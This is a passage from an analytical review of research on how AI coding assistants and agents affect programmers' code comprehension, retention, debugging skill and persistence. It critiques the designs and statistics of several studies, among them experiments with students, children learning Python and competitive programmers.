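Comprehension has a similar problem. The study didn't randomly assign it, and students who understood their code well were probably also better at writing JavaScript. Random assignment of the agent supports the conclusions that it raised initial accuracy and lowered comprehension, but doesn't show that the lower comprehension made the code harder to extend.

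The chatbot users had also had more practice with the chatbot that both groups used for the extension. They had just spent up to 50 minutes writing code with it, while the agent users had a five-minute warm-up. If the chatbot users did have an advantage after accounting for their starting code, part of it may have come from this practice instead of from knowing their own program. A better test would randomly assign some agent users to study their code before extending it, which would improve their understanding without changing the code they started from.

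### Prompting and accepting edits

Balepur and colleagues also looked at how the 27 agent users wrote prompts and dealt with the agent's edits. Many students did more than one of the things in the table, so the rows overlap:

| What the student did at least once | Students | Comprehension | Initial quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 64% | 69% |
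| Copied the task's criteria | 25 | 65% | 67% |
| Asked the agent to fix a problem | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Rewrote the criteria in terms of code | 9 | 74% | 68% |
| **Edits** | | | |
| Sent another prompt, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Rejected them or changed the code by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted them all at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted them file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

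The paper concludes that students who copied the criteria had the lowest comprehension. But 25 of the 27 students did this, so their average is bound to be close to the whole group's, and the six who asked for explanations scored slightly lower. A further analysis, based on the share of each kind of prompt each student wrote, found higher comprehension among students with a larger share of technical prompts.

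However, students chose their own style, as Shen and Tamkin's participants had. One prompt read "Broadcast statusMessage to a p tag under the h1 tag". Somebody who writes this already knows what the tags are and what the program calls its message, so the prompt may reflect the student's understanding of the code rather than cause it. Students who accepted edits file by file had scored 11 points higher on the initial quiz than those who let the agent's edits through automatically, so some of the 16-point gap in comprehension between the two groups probably reflects what they knew beforehand. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents could respond to low-effort prompts by nudging users to review their code. That may be worth trying, but it is hard to tell from this comparison how much it would help.

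The seven students who accepted edits file by file were a relatively careful and knowledgeable minority, yet their average was lower than the whole chatbot group's. With only seven people this could be chance, but it suggests that careful review didn't fully make up for not writing the code.

Agent users with shorter JavaScript files and a smaller proportion of comments also understood their code better. This is another correlation, and some students said comments had helped them. One said that comments showed where to add new features, but that the code as a whole was harder to understand because the student hadn't fully reviewed it.

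### Why students still preferred the agent

The students judged fairly accurately how well they understood their code. Their own ratings explained about a third of the variation in comprehension scores, which is more than one might expect from research on how poorly people judge their own learning. However, the figure combines both groups, so it partly reflects the difference between them.

Students who used the agent recognised that they understood less but still preferred it. Students who used the chatbot also preferred the agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their preference for using an agent in new tasks at 3.9, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 1.9 for no AI. They rated being able to switch between agent and chatbot slightly higher, at 4.1.

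Students' comments suggest why. One student said they hadn't had to think at all. Two saw no need to review the changes because they could look at the finished website. Another rarely reviewed them, even though they expected this to be "detrimental in the long run".

These choices were reasonable, since the students were building a throwaway game for extra credit and didn't know that anyone would ask about the code. The experiment measures what people learn about an agent's code when they have little reason to study it. Engineers who expect to maintain the code have a better reason to read it and might understand much more.

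### When people can look at the code

In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (*IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, 2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues found a smaller loss of understanding in a larger and more varied group. Their 69 participants were 47 students, eight academic researchers and 14 professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Each person wrote one program from scratch and changed an existing one, doing one task with AI and the other without, in random order. The professionals, for example, wrote a program to manage a list of gifts and added features to the game Snake.

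Participants had up to 75 minutes per task. For the task with AI, they had GitHub Copilot and could use any other AI tool. The researchers didn't record how people used these tools, so it's unclear how many delegated the work and how many only asked for help. The study is therefore less direct evidence about agents than Balepur and colleagues' experiment.

After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about the participant's code. The questions were about where the program did a particular thing, how it worked, or why the participant had written it that way. The researchers read all 1,170 questions and discarded 120 that were trivial or made little sense. They then marked the written answers without knowing who had used AI. Participants had 20 minutes to answer, and unlike the students who built zic-zac-zoe, they could look at their code.

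The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without, a difference of roughly one wrong answer, since there were usually about eight questions. After accounting for differences between people and tasks, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 1 to 11, p = 0.016). The true effect may be somewhat larger, because many people without AI answered everything correctly and couldn't have scored higher.

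The effect also varied between participants. Undergraduates averaged almost the same with AI (82%) as without (85%). The largest gap was among master's students who wrote a set of tests from scratch, who averaged 55% with AI and 93% without. But only 12 people in total did this task, so the comparison is very uncertain. Over both of their tasks, master's students averaged 62% with AI and 75% without, a much smaller gap, which suggests that those with AI did at least as well on the other task as those without.

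The percentage of correct answers also doesn't measure how much code people had to understand. Someone who finishes 35% of a program and can explain all of it may understand less code in total than someone who finishes 84% and gets one question in eight wrong. The students with the agent had more complete games, so they too may have understood more code in total. But a person who maintains a program is responsible for all of it, and a fault may be in the part she doesn't understand.

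Being able to look at the code may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. If so, people can recover much of what they missed while the AI was writing by reading the code afterward. Participants in the European study seem to have done this. While answering questions, they switched between files a median of 44 times after working with AI and 26 times after working alone. The programs written with AI were longer, but that explained only part of the difference. Participants also took a median of 14 minutes to answer after working with AI, compared with 11 after working alone, but this difference was not statistically significant when Martin-Lopez and colleagues looked only at the first session. It's therefore unclear how much extra time the rereading takes.

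## Beginners tested again after a delay

The programmers in these experiments answered questions about their code soon after finishing it, but students have to remember what they learn for much longer. Two experiments tested beginners soon after they programmed and again later. Bergh and Vassar found that university students who had used ChatGPT remembered less than those who hadn't, both immediately and two days later. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023) found that children who had learned Python with an AI code generator did about as well as other children on the first test and, if anything, better a week later.

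### University students with ChatGPT

Bergh and Vassar recruited 59 computer science students at the University of New South Wales who were taking their first programming course or had recently finished it. The students had 30 minutes for three C programming tasks. Each task gave them a short program with one unfinished function, and the later tasks were harder. Half of the screen showed the task, and the other half showed either ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, or Google with its AI features switched off. Students could paste anything into either one, including the full instructions.

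They then took the ten-question quiz on their work, and answered the same questions online 48 hours later. Three markers scored every answer without knowing which group the student was in. The analysis covers 55 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 with web search:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the three tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz score, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Quiz score, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
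| Accurately recalled a line of their code, immediately | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code, after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |
| Recalled no line at all, immediately | 24% | 4% |
| Recalled no line at all, after 48 hours | 41% | 4% |
| Share of the code they called their own | 45% | 81% |

The gap in quiz scores was 0.71 standard deviations on the first quiz and 0.77 on the second, about as large as the effect Shen and Tamkin found with experienced programmers. It grew by only about one percentage point over the two days, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The students with ChatGPT therefore seem to have learned less while working, rather than forgotten faster, although the paper's title refers to "lower retention".

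However, the experiment was a weak test of forgetting, because both groups' scores fell by only a point or two. Answering the questions once gave the students practice in retrieving the answers, and they knew that a second quiz was coming. They also took the second quiz outside the laboratory, where they could have looked things up. If Bergh and Vassar had given some students only the later quiz, they could have measured forgetting without the practice.

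Scores fell more on the question about a line of code. With half credit for partly accurate lines, the average fell from 90% to 81% in the search group and from 62% to 52% in the ChatGPT group. Both groups lost about ten points, so they again forgot at similar rates.

Remembering a line of one's own submission doesn't show that one can program, since somebody may remember it without knowing why it works, and a good programmer may forget it and write an equally good one the next day. The result doesn't depend on this question, because the gap on the other nine is still about ten points. But Bergh and Vassar don't report scores on general concepts separately from those on details of the students' own solutions, and they didn't ask anyone to write a new program without help. The experiment is therefore good evidence that students with ChatGPT remembered less about the work they had just done,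 but much weaker evidence that they had become less able programmers than the other students.

The students who used ChatGPT probably remembered less partly because they spent less time on the tasks, an average of 16.4 minutes compared with 24.1 for the search group. Both groups took about four minutes on the first task. On the third, the search group took 11.4 minutes and the ChatGPT group 5.9, with three students finishing in under a minute. Students also rated their mental effort from 1 to 9 after each task. Both groups averaged about 2.9 on the first task, but by the third the search group's average had risen to 5.2 and the ChatGPT group's to only 4.0. The two groups did not differ significantly in how difficult they found the tasks, so the ChatGPT group apparently noticed the tasks getting harder but did not put in much more effort.

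Bergh and Vassar can't separate the effect of spending less time from the effect of thinking less. If the loss comes from spending less time, a student could make up for it by studying the finished code for the eight minutes she saved. If it comes from not having to find the solution herself, studying the code afterwards would help less.

ChatGPT users called 45% of the code their own on average, but their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the instructions or the starting code and accepted ChatGPT's solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. For many of those who pasted, a low figure was accurate because ChatGPT had written the program. Bergh and Vassar don't report whether the other 14 remembered as much as the search group. Such a comparison would still have the same weakness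 as Shen and Tamkin's six patterns, because the students chose how to use ChatGPT.

One student asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and reply with questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second task. The analysis excludes this student and two from the search group who also never reached the third task. Those two had tried to use Google like a chatbot. Ordinary web search may be less natural for current students than it was for earlier ones, which could have lowered the search group's scores on the tasks.

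### Children learning Python with Codex

Kazemitabaar and colleagues did their experiment with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The 69 participants were 10 to 17 years old, 12.5 on average, and had never used a text-based programming language. They attended ten online sessions of about 90 minutes over three weeks. The first session introduced ideas such as loops and lists in Scratch, a language in which children build programs from blocks, and ended with a test. The researchers paired children with similar scores and randomly chose one of each pair to use Codex. Of the 90 children who started, 21 dropped out, with similar numbers from each group.

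The children then had seven training sessions, with 45 Python tasks that each had two parts. In the first part, they wrote a program, and the Codex group could describe what they wanted in English and have Codex insert the code. In the second part, everyone changed the program without AI. The researchers checked each submission as it came in and explained any mistakes. The day after training ended, and again a week later, the children wrote five programs, changed five others and answered 40 multiple-choice questions. Nobody had Codex, the Python guide or feedback during these tests.

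| Average score | Codex group | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | |
| Writing programs (with Codex) | 80.1% | 44.4% |
| Changing programs | 66.2% | 58.4% |
| **Next day** | | |
| Writing programs | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| Changing programs | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Multiple choice | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| **A week later** | | |
| Writing programs | 59.1% | 49.8% |
| Changing programs | 47.5% | 34.8% |
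| Multiple choice | 44.1% | 34.6% |

None of the differences in the two later tests was statistically significant. For writing programs a week later, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points worse with Codex to 25 points better, so a large loss of ability to write programs is unlikely. The interval for the first test runs from about 17 points worse to 13 points better, so that test alone would not have ruled out a large loss.

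It is less clear that the Codex group remembered more. Their writing score fell by only two points during the week, while the other group's fell by 13. But the children without AI also skipped 33% of the tasks in the later test, compared with 14% in the Codex group, so some of the difference may come from willingness to keep trying. The Codex group made more errors on the writing tasks, perhaps because they attempted more of them. They also said they were more eager to keep learning to program (p = 0.025). In the experiment on fractions, AI assistance made adults less persistent, but those adults lost their assistant suddenly in the middle of a session, whereas these children had worked without Codex on half of every task.

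Children who had done well on the Scratch test seem to account for most of the benefit. In the top half, those who had trained with Codex scored 86% on writing programs a week later, compared with 63% for those who hadn't. In the bottom half, the averages were 34% and 36%, respectively. This difference between the halves is tentative, because each group had only 16 to 18 children and the researchers made many such comparisons. It is plausible, though, since a child who already understands loops can learn from seeing one in Python.

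### Why the results might differ

The length of the delay can't explain why the two experiments disagree, because Bergh and Vassar's gap was already there on the first quiz. The disagreement also can't be explained by Codex being too weak to do the children's work, because it solved 41 of the 45 tasks when the researchers pasted in the task descriptions unchanged. Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues (2023) went through the logs for *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* and found that on 46% of the tasks, children had Codex write the whole program from a single prompt, usually a copy of the task description. The university students delegated about as much. Unlike ChatGPT, Codex gave no explanations, which one child complained about, so ChatGPT should have been better for learning.

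Age and experience may have contributed. The children without Codex averaged only 44% on the writing tasks during training, while the university students without ChatGPT scored 69%. Someone who can't solve a problem alone gets little practice at it, and may learn more from seeing a program that works. This is probably part of why Anderson's LISP tutor helped students. But if age and experience were the main explanation, the weakest children should have gained the most from Codex, and they appear to have gained nothing.

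The experiments also measured different things. Bergh and Vassar asked students what they remembered about three particular programs, while Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked children to write and change new ones. The children might also have done badly if asked to recite their code. Balepur and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single experiment, where students with an agent often failed to recognise their own code but extended it about as well as the others did. This difference doesn't explain all the evidence, because Shen and Tamkin's AI group did much worse on a quiz that was about the library rather than anyone's own program.

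The most convincing explanation is the practice built into the children's training. After Codex had written a program, a child had to change it by hand, which meant working out what it did and where the new code should go. The children did this dozens of times, with feedback, over more than ten hours. Bergh and Vassar's students worked for at most half an hour before the quiz, always with ChatGPT. Kazemitabaar and colleagues say that the children may have learned from this second part of each task.

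The children also used the time they saved to do more tasks. The sessions had a fixed length, and the faster Codex group got through 91% of the tasks, compared with 79% for the others. Goedecke expected that, under these conditions, AI users would make up for learning less from each task. The university students with ChatGPT finished early instead of doing more tasks.

Neither experiment tests this explanation directly, because every child had to make the changes by hand. A researcher could test it by letting half of the Codex users skip the changes. The logs offer only indirect evidence. After having Codex write a whole program from one prompt, children scored 62% on changing it, compared with 73% after writing some or all of it themselves. This gap may reflect harder tasks rather than a poorer understanding of the AI's programs, because children used Codex on 84% of the tasks about loops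 and lists but only 48% of the first, basic ones, and the later programs were harder to change whoever had written them. Children who used single prompts more often also tended to do worse on the final tests, but none of these relationships was statistically significant.

### Evidence from programming courses

Two small experiments can't settle how AI affects beginners, so averages over many studies are useful. According to Bergh and Vassar, a meta-analysis by Alanazi, Soh and colleagues (2025), *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence Tools on Learning Outcomes in Computer Programming*, found that students with AI worked faster and scored higher but did not learn significantly more. Only the finding about scores has much support. In four studies, students with AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.37).

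The time saving, also from four studies, was 0.69 standard deviations. The abstract describes it as significant, but the p-value is 0.34. The printed confidence interval, from −2.13 to −0.74, doesn't contain the estimate of −0.69. The upper limit is probably a misprint for +0.74, which would fit both the estimate and the p-value. The result for learning, a gain of 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.41), comes from three studies in which students rated how successful they felt and how easy they found the material. Since people judge their own learning poorly, these ratings are weak evidence of whether the students learned anything.

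In their preregistered study *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) counted only exam results as learning. They screened thousands of records and found ten suitable studies, with 1,069 school and university students in total. Students taught with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47).

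This average combines two kinds of exam. In three of the studies, students could use AI during the exam, and their advantage was 0.76 standard deviations. In the other seven, they could not, and the difference was −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24). Only these seven are evidence about skill formation, because the other three measured performance with AI. The seven studies suggest that AI made little difference, on average, to what students could do alone.

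An average loss as large as the one on Bergh and Vassar's quiz therefore looks unlikely in ordinary teaching. This may be because students who learn little from an exercise can still learn the material before the exam, while Bergh and Vassar's students had no such chance. But the average is compatible with a modest loss, and the results varied so widely that AI could have done real harm in some of these classrooms and good in others. Six of the ten studies didn't assign students to groups at random, and the search ended in December 2025, before the experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Bergh and Vassar appeared.

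Maier and colleagues detected no difference between university students and schoolchildren, which is slight evidence that age doesn't explain why Bergh and Vassar's result differs from the children's. They also detected no difference between short and long studies, but they could have missed even a fairly large effect of length because only three studies lasted more than ten weeks.

It is hard to keep half of a class from using AI for a whole course, but the groups can take turns. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) used this design in a first-year C course, where each group worked with ChatGPT for part of the time and without it for the rest. This is fair to the students and makes differences in ability matter less. But everybody has used ChatGPT by the end, so the final exam can't show how it affected their learning.

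*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a semester-long randomised trial in a compulsory introductory course at a large North American university, had a better way of testing students after a delay. In week 8, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of four versions of a lesson on using AI for learning, so the trial compared ways of teaching students to use AI rather than comparing students with and without AI. Students took the first tests at home, with chatbots available. About six weeks later, they took another on paper, without AI, during the supervised final exam. A trial that gave only some students an assistant could use the same kind of exam, which would avoid the doubts about Bergh and Vassar's second quiz.

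## Debugging and independent problem solving without the assistant

The evidence that AI weakens debugging skill in general is still mostly indirect. Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap between people with and without AI on their debugging questions, but those questions all concerned one library. Other researchers have recorded people debugging with AI available, or have taken the AI away partway through a session. People who lost it solved fewer problems than those who had never had it, and they tended to give up more often, but the problems were fractions and reading questions.

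### The steps of debugging

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin et al., 2025) distinguishes a failure, which is an observable malfunction, from a fault, which is the mistake in the code that causes it. Debugging means working back from the failure to the fault. A programmer first reproduces the failure, ideally with the smallest input that still triggers it. She forms a hypothesis about the cause and narrows down the location by checking what the program has stored at different points. She tests the hypothesis by predicting what the program will do if she is right, then running it. She repairs the code only after this test, then checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

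Suppose a program collects temperatures from two weather stations:

```python
readings = {"north": [], "south": []}

def record(station, temperature):
    if station in readings:
        readings[station].append(temperature)

def average(station):
    return sum(readings[station]) / len(readings[station])

record("North", 10)
record("south", 20)
print(average("north"))
```

The last line fails with the message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", and Python points to the calculation in `average`. If the programmer pastes only the message and that function into a chat assistant, she may well get this back:

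```python
def average(station):
    if not readings[station]:
        return 0
    return sum(readings[station]) / len(readings[station])
```

The error disappears, but the program now reports 0 degrees for the north station, which measured 10. The fault is in `record`, which ignores any name that isn't in `readings`, including "North" with a capital letter. The program still loses that reading, but because 0 is a believable temperature, the output no longer shows that anything is wrong. Huang and colleagues would call this repair valid, because it removes the failure that the programmer saw, but not correct, because the fault remains.

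A programmer who followed the steps would ask why the list is empty when the station has sent a reading. Printing `readings` just before the last line shows that it contains the 20 but not the 10, so the problem starts in `record`, before the program calculates any average. If the capital letter is the cause, `record("north", 10)` should work, and it does. She can then make `record` convert names to lower case and raise an error for any name that still doesn't match a station. She also checks that the south station still works and decides what `average` should do for a station that really has no readings.

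An assistant that had seen the whole program would probably have found the real fault, and a coding agent could run the program and carry out every step itself. The repair would be better, but the programmer would get even less practice. With a chat assistant, she still reproduces the failure and runs the repaired program, while the assistant suggests the cause, locates the fault and writes the repair. With an agent, she may do none of these steps. Either way, she doesn't practice tracing a symptom to a cause elsewhere in the program, a skill she will need when the AI's repair doesn't work.

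Finding the cause of a bug can be most of the work of debugging. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) describes an experiment by Böhme and colleagues in which 12 professional engineers spent a combined month locating, explaining and fixing 27 real bugs. The engineers found four of the bugs very difficult to diagnose because certain functions, settings or data structures were undocumented.

According to research reviewed in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), even without AI, beginners tend to make superficial changes and rerun the program without a clear hypothesis, and learning to write code doesn't automatically teach them to debug it. For some beginners, AI may therefore replace practice that wasn't very good. It can also preserve the bad habit. Students in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026) described feeding faulty code back to the AI to try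 again. Someone who does this repeatedly without examining the changes is still rerunning the program without a hypothesis, but with the AI making the edits.

### Beginners with ChatGPT and Copilot

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, watched 21 students in a first programming course write a short C++ program to read a series of numbers and report whether more were positive or negative. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and they thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their teacher, one of the researchers, had encouraged them to use both tools from the first day of the course and often discussed the tools' mistakes in class.

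All but one of the 21 participants finished within the 35 minutes allowed, and the average time was 17 minutes. But ten had trouble managing their own problem solving. For example, they misread the task or stuck with a wrong solution because it looked nearly finished. Based on the times in the paper, these ten took about 23 minutes on average and the other 11 took about 12. The ten also accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, while the others accepted about a quarter.

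One student wrote a program that counted even and odd numbers instead of positive and negative ones. When it gave wrong answers, the student pasted the code and some test cases into ChatGPT and asked what was wrong. ChatGPT replied that some variables had no starting value. This was a real fault, but it didn't cause the wrong answers. The student fixed one of the variables and declared that the program worked. Only after more failed tests and another look at the task description did the student notice the mistake, and then had a correct program within three minutes. The student hadn't given ChatGPT the description, and so was better placed than ChatGPT to find the cause.

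Another student accidentally deleted the word "if" from a condition, and the compiler misleadingly reported a missing semicolon. The student pasted in only that message, and ChatGPT suggested a semicolon in the wrong place. After the student pasted in the code as well, ChatGPT identified and explained the error. A third student got a correct explanation of a misplaced bracket but didn't understand how to act on it, and eventually changed the program to match one that ChatGPT had written. That student said afterwards that ChatGPT had helped to "validate my initial problem solving".

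These recordings show in detail how debugging with AI can go wrong, but not how often AI is the cause. Everyone in the study had access to AI, and an earlier study by Prather and colleagues had found several of the same difficulties in students who worked without it. The new problems included Copilot's constant suggestions, which interrupted several students while they were thinking. Current models would solve this exercise from a single prompt, so a student today might never have to debug it.

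### Working in an unfamiliar program

Professional programmers mostly work on existing programs, where a fault may be far from the code they have just written. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) studied ten third- and fourth-year students, all with an A or A− in a web development course, as they added two similar features to an existing sports application of 3,818 lines. The students had up to 30 minutes for each feature and worked without Copilot on the first and with it on the second.

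With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the feature in 35% less time (p = 0.04) and passed an average of 6.3 of the 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it (p = 0.01). Part of this gain may come from practice, because they already knew the application by the time they got Copilot. They spent less of their time searching the web (2% instead of 14%) and writing code (20% instead of 30%). They also spent less time in the browser's developer tools, where programmers inspect a running page, and more time running tests. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant, but they would fit a shift from investigating faults to checking whether the AI's code passes.

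The students weren't asked to find faults, but *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) used the same application and the same two features with 15 graduate students, and added questions about the code. For one question, students imagined that the fields in a form weren't resetting properly and had to say which function they would check to find the bug. Copilot halved the time for the first part of the feature and raised the number of tests passed from 4.2 to 7.2. Overall scores on the questions were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it (p = 0.59), and scores on the questions about bugs didn't differ significantly either.

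This is weak evidence that Copilot did not harm the students' ability to find bugs. Each set of questions contained only two about bugs, and 15 people are too few to detect anything but a large effect. The students also used Copilot second again, after half an hour in the same application. That practice should have raised their scores, so it could have hidden a small loss of understanding. The students who understood the code better went back about 11 times to look at code they had just written, compared with twice for the others, but they may have found it easier to check because they understood more.

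### Repairing faults with and without AI

Huang and colleagues tested debugging more directly. They gave 25 volunteers up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs in Eiffel, an uncommon programming language. Ten volunteers could ask GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the other 15 had no AI. One program was meant to check whether a number is prime but carried on after finding a divisor, and another searched a queue in the wrong direction.

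The volunteers checked their repairs with a tool that tries to prove mathematically that a program meets its written specification. This makes it much harder for a change that only hides the symptom to pass as a repair. In the temperature example, such a tool would have rejected `record` if the specification had required the function to store every reading.

The group without AI repaired more programs correctly and submitted fewer wrong repairs. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task. Some got into what Huang and colleagues call a hallucination loop, in which the model proposes a plausible repair, the proof fails, and the programmer spends a long time trying to fix an idea that had no basis. But the volunteers with AI weren't simply copying its code. Half of them never pasted any of it, and pasted code ended up in a final answer only once.

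The groups were too small for significance tests, and the researchers ran none. The groups may also have differed from the start, because all four people who didn't turn up had been assigned to use AI. Results from a small 2024 model working in an uncommon language are a poor guide to how well people debug with today's models. Nobody in the AI group had to work without AI afterwards, so the experiment measured assisted performance and can't show whether anyone's own debugging skill changed.

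If AI only explains an error, the programmer still has to repair it, so the risk of losing practice should be lower, but the benefit also seems small. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compared Python's standard error messages with two AI-written versions, a short, practical one and a longer one meant to support the reader's reasoning. Programmers recruited online found the AI-written messages more readable and less demanding, especially the short ones, but did not repair significantly more programs or work significantly faster. In an earlier experiment, *Not the Silver Bullet* (2024), 106 students in an introductory course repaired programs using ordinary compiler messages, messages written by an expert or explanations from GPT-4. It concluded that the AI explanations were ineffective in practice.

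One likely reason is that an error message describes the failure, and the fault may be somewhere else. A clear explanation of division by zero wouldn't lead anyone to `record`. Students seem to value help finding the fault more than an explanation of the message. In Kurniawan, Noller and colleagues' *Designing for Novice Debuggers* (2025), undergraduates tried CodeHinter, a tool that combines AI with traditional debugging aids and is meant to keep students involved in the repair. They found it highly effective and rated its help in locating errors as its most valuable feature.

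*Enhancing Debugging Skills with AI-Powered Assistance* (2026) reports a trial of a similar tool with 20 engineering students. Only eight used it, probably because many were struggling with the programming language. Three students praised its help in finding the bug, and some asked for it to supply corrected code too, which would have removed most of the practice students still had.

These are students' opinions of the tools, not measurements of what they could do afterwards. Showing students where a mistake is might teach them where to look next time, or it might keep them from learning how to look. Anderson's LISP tutor, which also pointed out mistakes, gives some reason for optimism, but its students still wrote most of the code themselves.

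### What people do when the assistant disappears

Debugging often means continuing after several ideas have failed, so it matters whether AI makes people quicker to give up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. People in the AI groups could use GPT-5 until the last three problems, which everyone tried without it. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so people could get them by typing "answer?". People could skip any problem, and skipping or answering incorrectly didn't affect their pay.

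| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test without being able to do fractions. As a result, the exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. For the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is a small effect (d = 0.20, p = 0.019) but the more reliable estimate for fractions.

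The evidence about persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in two of the three experiments, but not in the second (p = 0.24). In all three, extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in problems solved. The rest came from people who tried and got the answer wrong.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who hadn't used it solved 89%. These groups had done similarly well on the test beforehand. But that test had three easy problems, and people chose how to use the AI, so the differences could still reflect ability or motivation.

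The researchers suggest that people who get answers within seconds start to find unaided work unusually laborious and never discover what they could have done alone. A simpler possibility is that the control group was better warmed up, because it had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems, while many in the AI group had done few or none themselves. Most adults learned fractions at school, so the AI group may have learned the skill equally well but, in Bjork's terms, found it harder to retrieve at that moment. The researchers tested people only immediately after removing the AI and acknowledge that the effect might not last for hours or days.

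It is unclear how much of this carries over to programming. A fraction problem has a known method and takes a minute or two. A programmer looking for a bug doesn't know how long the search will take or whether she is on the right track, so being less willing to continue could hurt her more. But she can run the program to get new clues, and she usually has a better reason to finish than someone on a flat fee. She is also less likely to lose her assistant in the middle of a task. The nearest evidence from programming suggests the opposite effect, since the children who had trained with Codex later skipped fewer tasks than the others.

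### Stronger and weaker programmers

Prather and colleagues argue that AI could widen the gap between students who are already doing well and those who are struggling. In their study, students with lower course grades took longer to finish (a correlation of −0.73) and had more of the new, AI-related difficulties (−0.50). But weaker students usually take longer on programming tasks even without AI, so showing that AI widened the gap would require a comparison with similar students who didn't use it. The results don't rule out that AI narrowed the gap, since nearly everyone finished.

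Shihab and colleagues also found that the four students who passed the most tests spent less of their coding time pasting from Copilot's chat than the other six did. The researchers ranked the students on their combined results with and without Copilot, so the four may have been better programmers who needed to paste less. Because all ten had earned top grades in web development, the comparison provides little evidence about students who struggle.

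In Huang and colleagues' experiment, less experienced programmers repaired more programs with AI than without it, while experienced programmers did slightly better without it. The less experienced group relied on AI heavily, sending an average of 25 prompts compared with about five for the experienced group. These results don't necessarily conflict with Prather and colleagues' argument, because a novice could gain the most from AI while it is available and still learn the least.

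The randomised experiment with children learning Python is better evidence. The stronger half of the students appeared to benefit from Codex and the weaker half neither gained nor lost, though this pattern could be due to chance. Stronger students plausibly get more out of AI, but there is little evidence so far that weaker students end up less able than they would have been without it.

If stronger programmers benefit more, this may be partly because they can act on their doubts about the code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 non-developers, novice developers and professionals who have AI write code from their descriptions. The three groups were about equally aware that the code might be faulty, but the professionals checked it more consistently. Less experienced respondents often suspected a fault but could not find it.

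## Eight years of practice records from competitive programmers

Most of the experiments so far lasted between an hour and a few weeks, so they can't show how AI affects people who practise programming for years. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for longer-term effects in the public records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Among the majority who never reached the finals of a contest that bans AI, those whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved slightly less. Among recent entrants who did reach such finals, a shift towards this style of practice was associated with slightly better results. But the records don't show who used AI, and both associations have other plausible explanations.

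### Ratings and AI-free contests

Competitive programmers write short programs to solve algorithmic problems under a time limit. On Codeforces, the largest online platform, a contest has about five problems and lasts about two hours (Pan, Gao and colleagues, *FAIR*, 2025). When a contestant submits a program, the site immediately runs it against hidden tests and accepts or rejects it. After each contest, ratings change according to contestants' ranks and the strength of their opponents, much as in chess. A rating below 1200 makes someone a "newbie", 1600 an "expert" and 2400 a "grandmaster". People can also practise between contests without affecting their rating.

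In September 2024, Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov announced that contestants were banned from giving problems to an AI but could still use it for practice. People compete from home, so the site can't check who complies. The Japanese platform AtCoder went further in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement*, prohibiting all generative AI except for translating the problems.

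In-person contests are a better measure of what people can do without outside help. The two best known are the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which three students from one university share a computer for five hours, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which school students compete individually over two days. Organisers search participants and put their computers on a local network without internet access. The rules Yao checked don't mention AI, because their bans on personal devices and outside help already exclude it. Contestants must qualify for the finals, and medals help them get university places and jobs, so they have much more reason to try hard than people taking a quiz for a flat fee.

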